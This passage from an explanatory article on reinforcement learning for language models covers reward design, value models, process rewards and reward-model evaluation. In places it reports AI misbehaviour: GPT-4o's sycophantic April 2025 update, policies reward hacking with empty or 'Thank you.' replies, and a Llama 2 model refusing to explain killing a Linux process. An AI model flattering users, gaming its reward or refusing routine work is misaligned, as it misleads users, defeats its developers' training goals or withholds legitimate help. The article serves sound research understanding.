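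The researchers got better results when they changed the reward function so that a short response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. With GDPO, this gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of responses were too long. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong responses, as a designer would expect.

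Gates can also block opposite exploits. An image-captioning model can cover more of the picture by writing longer captions, or avoid mistakes by leaving things out. Ye and colleagues therefore count the reward for good writing only if the caption's length falls within a set range relative to a reference caption.

Safety is the hardest reward to handle in a sum, because other rewards can outweigh it. If only one rollout in a group of four breaks a safety rule, its normalised safety score is −1.73. If that rollout is also one standard deviation above average on each of two other rewards, its total is +0.27, and the update makes the unsafe response more likely.

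In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated patient to train a model to talk with people who have dementia. If a judge finds a serious safety violation anywhere in a conversation, their algorithm discards all the other scores and gives every turn an advantage of −λ. They say this places every unsafe conversation below every safe one, but that is true only if λ exceeds 5, because a safe turn can score as low as −5 with their five other reward channels.

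On 200 test scenarios, the violation rate was 11.5% with GRPO and 7.6% with GDPO. Adding the veto to GDPO reduced it to 2.8%, while the quality-of-care score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method, which also rewards improvements in the patient's state after each turn, had a violation rate of 2.1% and a quality score of 0.82. Language models simulated the patient and judged the results, so these figures are weak evidence of safety with real patients.

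The learning algorithm can also maximise one score while constraining another. Safe RLHF (2024) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. It does this by raising the weight on harm when the average exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. This suits goals that no fixed reward function could express, like the earlier example of the most helpful assistant whose average safety score is not negative. But a few severe violations can still keep the average within the limit if most responses are harmless. A veto applies to every violation the judge detects, though it gives a nearly safe response no more credit than a disastrous one.

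### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which a new reward seems to have weakened an existing one. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

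In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update had made several changes, including adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

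Adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. Suppose a reward has a standard deviation of 1, and a developer adds an independent reward with the same standard deviation. The total has a standard deviation of 1.41, so after normalisation the original reward contributes only 71% as much to each advantage as before. OpenAI has not published its reward weights or normalisation method, so it isn't clear whether this effect contributed.

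OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users gave good results, and the release process did not include an evaluation of sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

### Random and wrong rewards

If algorithms alter rewards this much, how much of the learning comes from the reward? Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with increasingly poor rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

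| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 attempts by the original model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The wrong answers were ones the original model had given most often, so many may have been close to correct.

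The results varied by model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat when rewarded randomly or for wrong answers, and improved substantially only when rewarded for correct ones. Llama models benefited from informative rewards, but other rewards mostly left them unchanged or made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

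The researchers traced much of the gain to the model's tendency, acquired in pretraining, to write Python code in its solutions. Before the experiment, 65% of its solutions contained Python code, although it could not run it. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

Direct tests support this explanation. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. The format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses had to avoid Python to earn it.

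A pretrained habit explains which behavior became more common, but not why random rewards would strengthen it. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping bias as the cause. In their experiments, random rewards with clipping improved the score by about 21 points. Runs without clipping showed no reliable improvement, though some improved depending on the random seed. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism for future work, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

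*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal and that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy's choices less varied. According to the paper, stronger models gain because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. It also reports gains for models outside the Qwen family.

Test contamination is another possibility. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 switch to recalling memorised answers. That would explain how a model could have seen the test and still scored poorly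 at first. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its own training problems do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, but the model could still have memorised the test problems.

The prompt format may also account for part of the gain. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on the same test with its standard template and 69.0% with no template. Removing the template raised the score nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a gain from reinforcement learning should at least exceed the gain from adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

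*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on problems the researchers generated themselves, which rules out memorised test answers. Random rewards still produced large gains in some runs. The researchers then took two checkpoints of the same OLMo2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, after training had moved to higher-quality and task-focused data. They trained both on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times for each source of rollouts.

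| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy at the start | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both checkpoints received the same responses and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference between them. The gap between the mean gains and the best results shows that most runs improved far less than the best one. A developer could find the best run only by checking answers, so random rewards are not a practical substitute for a grader.

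In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a still later checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never exceeded 23%. They conclude that the starting model and the prompt both determine what training can bring out, even when the reward carries no information about correctness. Their results show that contamination cannot be the only cause, but not how much it contributed to the original Qwen results.

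These findings weaken many claims about new reward functions. A study that reports a 20-point gain on MATH-500 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B might have seen the same gain with random rewards. Shao and colleagues recommend testing rewards on several model families and comparing them with random and format-only rewards. That comparison is especially important in research on grader errors, which has relied almost entirely on Qwen models.

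## Value models and credit for individual steps

A single reward at the end of a long response gives no information about which steps earned it. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a solution fails, the update discourages its correct first line along with the mistake. Developers have two main ways to assign credit more finely, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. They can use a value model, which belongs to the learning algorithm and predicts how well the policy will do from each point, or a process reward model, which belongs to the reward specification and scores each step.

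### How a value model learns

In PPO for language models, the value model is usually a second copy of the language model, with a layer that outputs one number in place of the layer that predicts the next token.

The value model trains on the same rollouts as the policy. If a rollout receives one final reward R and γ is 1, the target at every token is R, and the loss is:

(V(s_t) − R)²

Even if each rollout earns either 0 or 1, a value model may predict 0.4, because the prediction with the lowest squared error over many similar rollouts is their average reward, which is the expected return.

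Engineers measure how well the value model's predictions V match R using explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R). A perfect value model scores 1. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a constant guess, and a negative score means it does worse.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) warn in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the algorithm should compute advantages with the old value model before updating it. If the value model were updated first and fit the batch's rewards exactly, the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

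### From one reward to an advantage for each token

The basic unit of credit is the temporal-difference error, the change in prospects from one action:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later events count. Suppose a policy tries to solve an equation in four steps, with γ = 1, and gets the wrong answer. The last column shows group comparison, before any division by the standard deviation, for a policy that succeeds on this problem 40% of the time.

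| Step | Value before | Value after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifies the equation | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.30 | +0.01 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Builds on the slip | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 (reward) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

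The calculation goes from the last step to the first. At λ = 0.5, the third step gets −0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.15, and the second gets −0.50 + 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.575.

At λ = 0, each advantage is that step's temporal-difference error. This identifies the step where the mistake occurred, but only because the value model is accurate. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_t). Errors in the value model then make the updates noisier without biasing them.

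At λ = 1, the useful first step gets −0.40 in this failed rollout, but its average credit over many rollouts is +0.30. After that step, 70% of rollouts succeed and give it +0.60, while 30% fail and give it −0.40. Group comparison relies on the same averaging but is usually noisier, because its baseline stays at 0.4 however well or badly the solution is going.

Values of λ between these extremes reduce noise but add some bias. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, the best values were between 0.96 and 0.99. Schulman and colleagues also show that GAE amounts to applying potential-based shaping, with the value model as the potential, and then using a steeper discount.

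### A value model fits one policy, reward and discount

A developer can write a reward function before choosing a policy, but a value depends on the policy, the reward and the discount factor together. The earlier half-finished maths problem was worth 0.4 to one policy and 0.9 to a stronger one. For the weaker policy, its value would also change with the reward or the discount:

- If wrong answers earn −1 instead of 0, the value becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.
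- If γ falls from 1 to 0.999 with 1,000 tokens still to write, the value becomes about 0.15.

A team that replaces its grader can keep the PPO code, but the old value model's predictions for the same text will be wrong until the team retrains it. Even doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, would make all its predictions half what they should be.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that knowledge of a policy's typical mistakes was more useful for predicting its success than broad knowledge of mathematics. They asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance that a particular 8-billion-parameter policy would complete a partial solution correctly. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when they gave it the policy's size and average success rate. A much smaller value model, trained on that policy's own results, had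 an error of 0.051.

### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

Developers often start the value model from the reward model's weights, since both networks read text and output a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this caused training to fail on long mathematical reasoning. Soon after they began training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The verifier checked only the final answer, so they looked for the cause in the algorithm.

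A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a value model, its predictions therefore rise as a response nears its end, even if the chance of success has not changed. Suppose this chance is 0.4 throughout a four-step response, but the model predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With λ = 0.95, the average advantages are about 0.29, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, when all four should be zero. Yuan and colleagues found this bias towards early tokens in their runs and attributed the shorter responses to it.

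The usual λ of 0.95, which comes from games and simulated robots where rewards arrive throughout an episode, caused a second problem. In a language model's response, the reward arrives at the end, and its weight 100 tokens earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. PPO implementations often use the same λ to build the value model's training targets. For early tokens, these targets then consist almost entirely of the value model's own later predictions, so its initial errors persist.

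Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, makes two fixes. Before the main training, it freezes the policy and trains the value model on actual returns. During the main training, it uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, with contexts of up to 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
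| VC-PPO with λ = 1 for the policy as well | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 38.9%. Accuracy after 100 steps of policy training rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of value-model pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining caused overfitting.

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the response:

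λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 · l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so credit reaches back over roughly 5% of the response in both cases. Almost all the information for the first tokens still comes from the value model, so its accuracy is crucial.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
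| VAPO without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| DAPO, an improved form of GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The ablations are strong evidence that PPO needed these repairs, but weaker evidence that value models beat group comparison, because some of VAPO's seven changes to PPO do not involve the value model. One of these was extra training on the policy's own correct answers, and VAPO scored 54 without it. DAPO does not appear to include this step, so the value model may account for only about four points of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO.

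### Why many pipelines dropped the value model

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why group comparison became the default. A value model is normally as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory needed. Developers can also restart a language model from the same prompt as often as they like, which is difficult with a physical robot, so extra samples can replace the value model's predictions. ReMax, an early method without a value model, used half as much GPU memory as PPO and trained twice as fast, with equal task performance.

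Value models are also hard to train. Shan and colleagues fitted ordinary value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to a fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger models were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between seeds. They think one pass through the network is too little computation to judge a partial solution. Their alternative model writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

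They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each method and averaged its accuracy on six mathematics tests. GRPO reached 50.2%, VC-PPO 50.4% and the reasoning value model 51.9%. VC-PPO learned faster at first, but its lead almost disappeared, so the large advantage in Yuan and colleagues' experiments did not carry over to this setting. The reasoning value model scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO but needed about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

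*ProCAP* (2026) points out that group comparison rewards harmful turns in successful attempts and penalises useful turns in failed ones. Group comparison also provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. A value model can still produce advantages in that case, because its predictions change within each attempt. It can also work with a single rollout per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in a group.

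### Long agent tasks

These drawbacks matter more for agents, which may take many turns to finish a task. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers chose PPO over GRPO. One reason was that a long session often splits into several training samples, for example when software condenses the history or hands part of the work to a second agent. These samples share an outcome but begin from different text, so it is unclear which ones to compare as a group. The developers also wanted to penalise a bad tool call without penalising the whole session.

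They had earlier spent considerable effort adjusting the algorithm to stop training from collapsing, before finding that much of the trouble came from the environment. About 16% of the early rollouts they audited contained a failure in the isolated test environment, and some of these failures corrupted the reward. Reducing the failure rate to below 2% made collapses roughly ten times rarer. A value model cannot fix these failures, because it learns from the same corrupted rewards.

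Other teams report that value models for agents need some training before the policy's training begins. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), which trains agents to operate iPhone apps, found that training the policy and value model together from the start was highly unstable. The solution was to train the value model alone for 15 steps and give it a learning rate 100 times the policy's. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) uses value pretraining and both λ adjustments for an agent that operates graphical interfaces.

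*T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, shows how inaccurate a value model can be. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, doubling the value model's learning rate, from 10 to 20 times that of the policy, raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11. At −39, the variance of the prediction errors was 40 times that of the returns. Even at 0.11, the value model explained only about a tenth of the variation in returns.

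Giving a value model information that the policy lacks can help it predict reward. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) compared group averages, ordinary value models and value models with extra information on small language models. Ordinary value models did better than group averages on a collection of reasoning puzzles, slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and worse on Sudoku. Value models with extra information, such as the solved Sudoku grid, did best on every task. The comparison did not account for the extra computation that a value model requires.

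They also found that results depended heavily on λ. On the reasoning puzzles, lowering it from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training. At that setting, the first token in the longest responses, at 8,192 tokens, still receives about 40% of the final reward, whereas at 0.95 it would receive almost none. Some earlier comparisons that favoured group averages may therefore have tested value models at a poor setting.

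Venkatraman and colleagues allow the value model to use a reference answer, or other rollouts and their rewards, because these do not depend on the token it is evaluating. They do not allow it to use the rollout's own outcome. KAT-Coder's value model can use that outcome, including the final pass or fail result and later turns. If it learned to predict the final reward R at every step, every temporal-difference error from that reward would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from success or failure. Copying the reward imperfectly would weaken the signal but not remove it.

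Researchers still disagree about whether long tasks need value models. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewards for the final outcome can be enough for long interactive tasks. It also notes that developers of some large agent models still use PPO.

### Two meanings of a step score

A process reward model scores each step of a response, but developers use the same name for models that measure different things. Some measure whether the step is correct. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, contains human judgements of this kind for steps in mathematical solutions. Others estimate the probability of eventual success, by having a policy complete the solution many times from that step and counting the correct answers. The two can disagree, as in these invented cases where the chance of success was 0.4 before the step:

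| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 0.40 |
| Starts a valid method that the policy rarely manages to finish | Yes | 0.10 |
| Makes a slip that the policy usually notices | No | 0.35 |

A probability of eventual success is a value function for the policy that wrote the completions, so it becomes outdated as the policy improves. A correctness score doesn't depend on the policy, so it can stay in a fixed specification. It also seems easier to get right, since Yang and colleagues cite research showing that labels estimated from completions are often worse than human labels.

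The two kinds of score should be used differently. When the score is a probability of success, the credit for a step is the change in the score, which is a temporal-difference error. These changes add up to the last score minus the first, so extra steps that leave the score unchanged receive no credit. Adding up the probabilities themselves would count the same chance of success again at every step.

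Using a score as a reward is also riskier than using it as a baseline, because errors in a process reward become part of the objective the policy is trained to maximise. As Shan and colleagues note, a value baseline does not change the expected objective, so the policy can gain little from the baseline's errors.

### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, which can produce the wrong ranking when each step has a score. Suppose a good step scores 0.9 and a wrong step scores 0.1.

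| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five good steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps, one of them wrong | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

The sum favours the flawed solution because every step adds to it, even if it repeats an earlier one. The average ranks the solutions correctly here, but padding can still hide a mistake, since a solution with 99 good steps and one wrong one averages 0.89. The minimum stays at 0.1 however many good steps the policy adds.

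Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE on this idea. They observed that people who use process reward models to choose among finished answers usually compare the lowest step scores. In PURE, the worst step's score becomes the return for that step and every step before it, and later steps get zero. To approximate this without rewriting the training code, they multiply each step's score r_i by a weight:

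w_i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

The code then adds up the weighted scores as usual. With T = 0.1, the setting they used, the five-step solution above totals 0.90 and the ten-step one 0.10.

The experiments used a process reward model trained on PRM800K to train several Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the rewards for individual reasoning steps made training collapse at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Using the minimum reward instead of the sum kept training stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3. Verifier rewards alone gave 48.3 and took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

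The collapse came from how the process reward model scored planning and execution, not from simple padding. The model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low, sometimes negative, scores to wrong attempts at carrying it out. Because credit was the sum of these scores, training reinforced the planning steps and discouraged the attempts, so the policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

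Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun producing irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." or empty ones. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores that could not take into account the missing solution.

Adding verifier rewards for a tenth of the problems stopped this and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that further gain came from one test, AMC23. On the other four tests, the average was 46.0 with both rewards and 45.4 with process rewards alone. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model gained more evenly from the combination.

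Another failure came from the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the step scores. When Cheng and colleagues based it on the average score per step, responses with more steps had more subtracted, even if their total reward was the same. The policy learned to put its entire solution into one step, leaving the process reward model with no separate steps to score.

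## Why a reward model that tests well can train a policy badly

Developers usually test a reward model before training a policy on it. They give it pairs of existing answers and count how often it ranks them as people did. A good result does not mean that the reward model can train any policy well, because a reward model is not a self-contained module.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the failure of this assumption "objective mismatch". Lambert and Calandra borrowed the term from research on systems that learn to predict their surroundings and use those predictions to plan. In such systems, a more accurate predictor does not always lead to better actions.

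In language-model training, reward model training increases agreement with labelled comparisons, policy training increases the score the reward model gives, and the final evaluation measures how well the policy does on benchmarks or with users. These three quantities need not rise together. Lambert and Calandra's examples include a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. They argue that reward models overvalue signs of caution and that policy training then exploits the error. Their position paper reports no experiments, but later studies have measured some of the links between the three quantities.

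### What a benchmark score predicts

RewardBench 2, the ranking test mentioned earlier, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on this test with their performance in two practical uses.

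One use was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without training the policy. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The test was much less informative for the other use, training with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3, with 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about 60.

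Some reward models with high scores trained the policy badly. This happened when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. The difference in starting model mattered most, even when it was small. Some of the unsuitable reward models came from the same Llama 3.1 family as the Tulu policy but were fine-tuned differently. Reducing the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

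Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of the finished network, using its data and training settings to build a new reward model from the same line of models as the policy. The mismatch may also help explain why a ready-made reward model in Weng and colleagues' experiments ranked answers better than a rubric but trained a worse policy.

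Two experiments from 2024 had already suggested this, although their models and benchmarks are now out of date. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to choose training data for copies of one Llama model, then collected 12,190 votes from users comparing the resulting policies. Reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that users liked less. The researchers had picked popular, high-scoring reward models, so this negative correlation may not hold for weaker ones. They trained the policies with a method that learns from fixed pairs of answers, not with PPO. In their own tests, a reward model's score in its weakest areas predicted the users' votes better than its average score, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

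*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model on answers from the policies it was meant to train. The model did well on a standard preference test, but on these answers it disagreed with human judgements 35% of the time according to the abstract, and about 40% according to the main text. Random guessing would disagree 50% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree with each other. Still, removing the prompts that caused the disagreements improved training, so at least some of the disagreements were harmful.

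### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor training signal. A ranking test checks only which answer scores higher, but the policy update also depends on the size of the difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this through reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary across the answers the current policy is likely to write.

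Here are two invented reward models that both rank four kinds of answer perfectly:

| Answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Rough | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Excellent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a weak policy writes wrong and rough answers equally often, and a strong policy writes good and excellent answers equally often.

| Policy | Variance under X | Variance under Y |
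|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2025 | 0.000625 |
| Strong | 0.000625 | 0.2025 |

Models X and Y would both get a perfect score on any ranking test, but they differ in how well they train a given policy. Model X can quickly train the weak policy to stop giving wrong answers, because its scores for that policy's answers differ by 0.90. Model Y's scores for the same answers differ by only 0.05, so a plain policy-gradient update is 18 times weaker. For the strong policy, however, Y is the better choice.

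Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The minimum holds whether improvement is measured by the reward model's score or by true quality. The proof starts from a known result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so the researchers also show that low variance prevents this.

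They derive two consequences for a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. First, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but trains it much faster. The inaccurate model works by giving a very high score to one good answer. Second, there are pairs of reward models, like X and Y, where each is better at training a different group of policies.

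The theory also explains why RewardBench 2 predicts the results of best-of-N selection better than those of PPO training. Best-of-N uses only the order of a reward model's scores, so a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for this method, however close together its scores are.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They varied how many of the training prompts came with answers from the policy, and put all the reward models on the same scale. They also tested the true reward and a version of it that kept the rankings but moved the scores closer together.

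| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the unflattened true reward did worse than some of its imitations. Over longer runs, the imitations stopped helping sooner, and some began to reduce true quality.

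After one pass, improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, and the flattened reward was designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

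In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in measured reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in quality.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a group of good and excellent answers would get the same advantages from model X's scores as from model Y's. Razin and colleagues' theorem does not include this division, but they report that their conclusions also hold in experiments with GRPO. The division enlarges small scoring errors along with small real differences, so it cannot fully compensate for a reward model that gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores.

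### When more reward means lower quality

Low variance slows improvement, but under overoptimisation true quality starts to fall while the measured reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against the smaller ones and used the large one to measure true quality.

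They described the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. True reward, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast true reward rises, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

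For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-N curve, then R = d(1 − 0.2d), and its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so each value of d corresponds to a number of answers, N.

| d | Answers to choose from (N) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
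| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes early. Going from 150 answers to 1,400 adds only 0.05, and choosing from 200 billion would be no better than taking the first answer.

The researchers found the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

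Gao and colleagues separate two causes, one of which is random error. Suppose the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for higher measured reward then selects for luck as much as quality, so each extra point of measured reward brings half a point of true quality. This makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't make quality fall.

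The fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then keeps making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped being useful.

These experiments leave out labeller error, because the large reward model was correct by definition. Real labellers can prefer answers that only appear to be good, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat that mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods with no separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

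### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed:

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the spread of true quality among answers. The term p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This share determines how much comparisons made for one prompt help with others.

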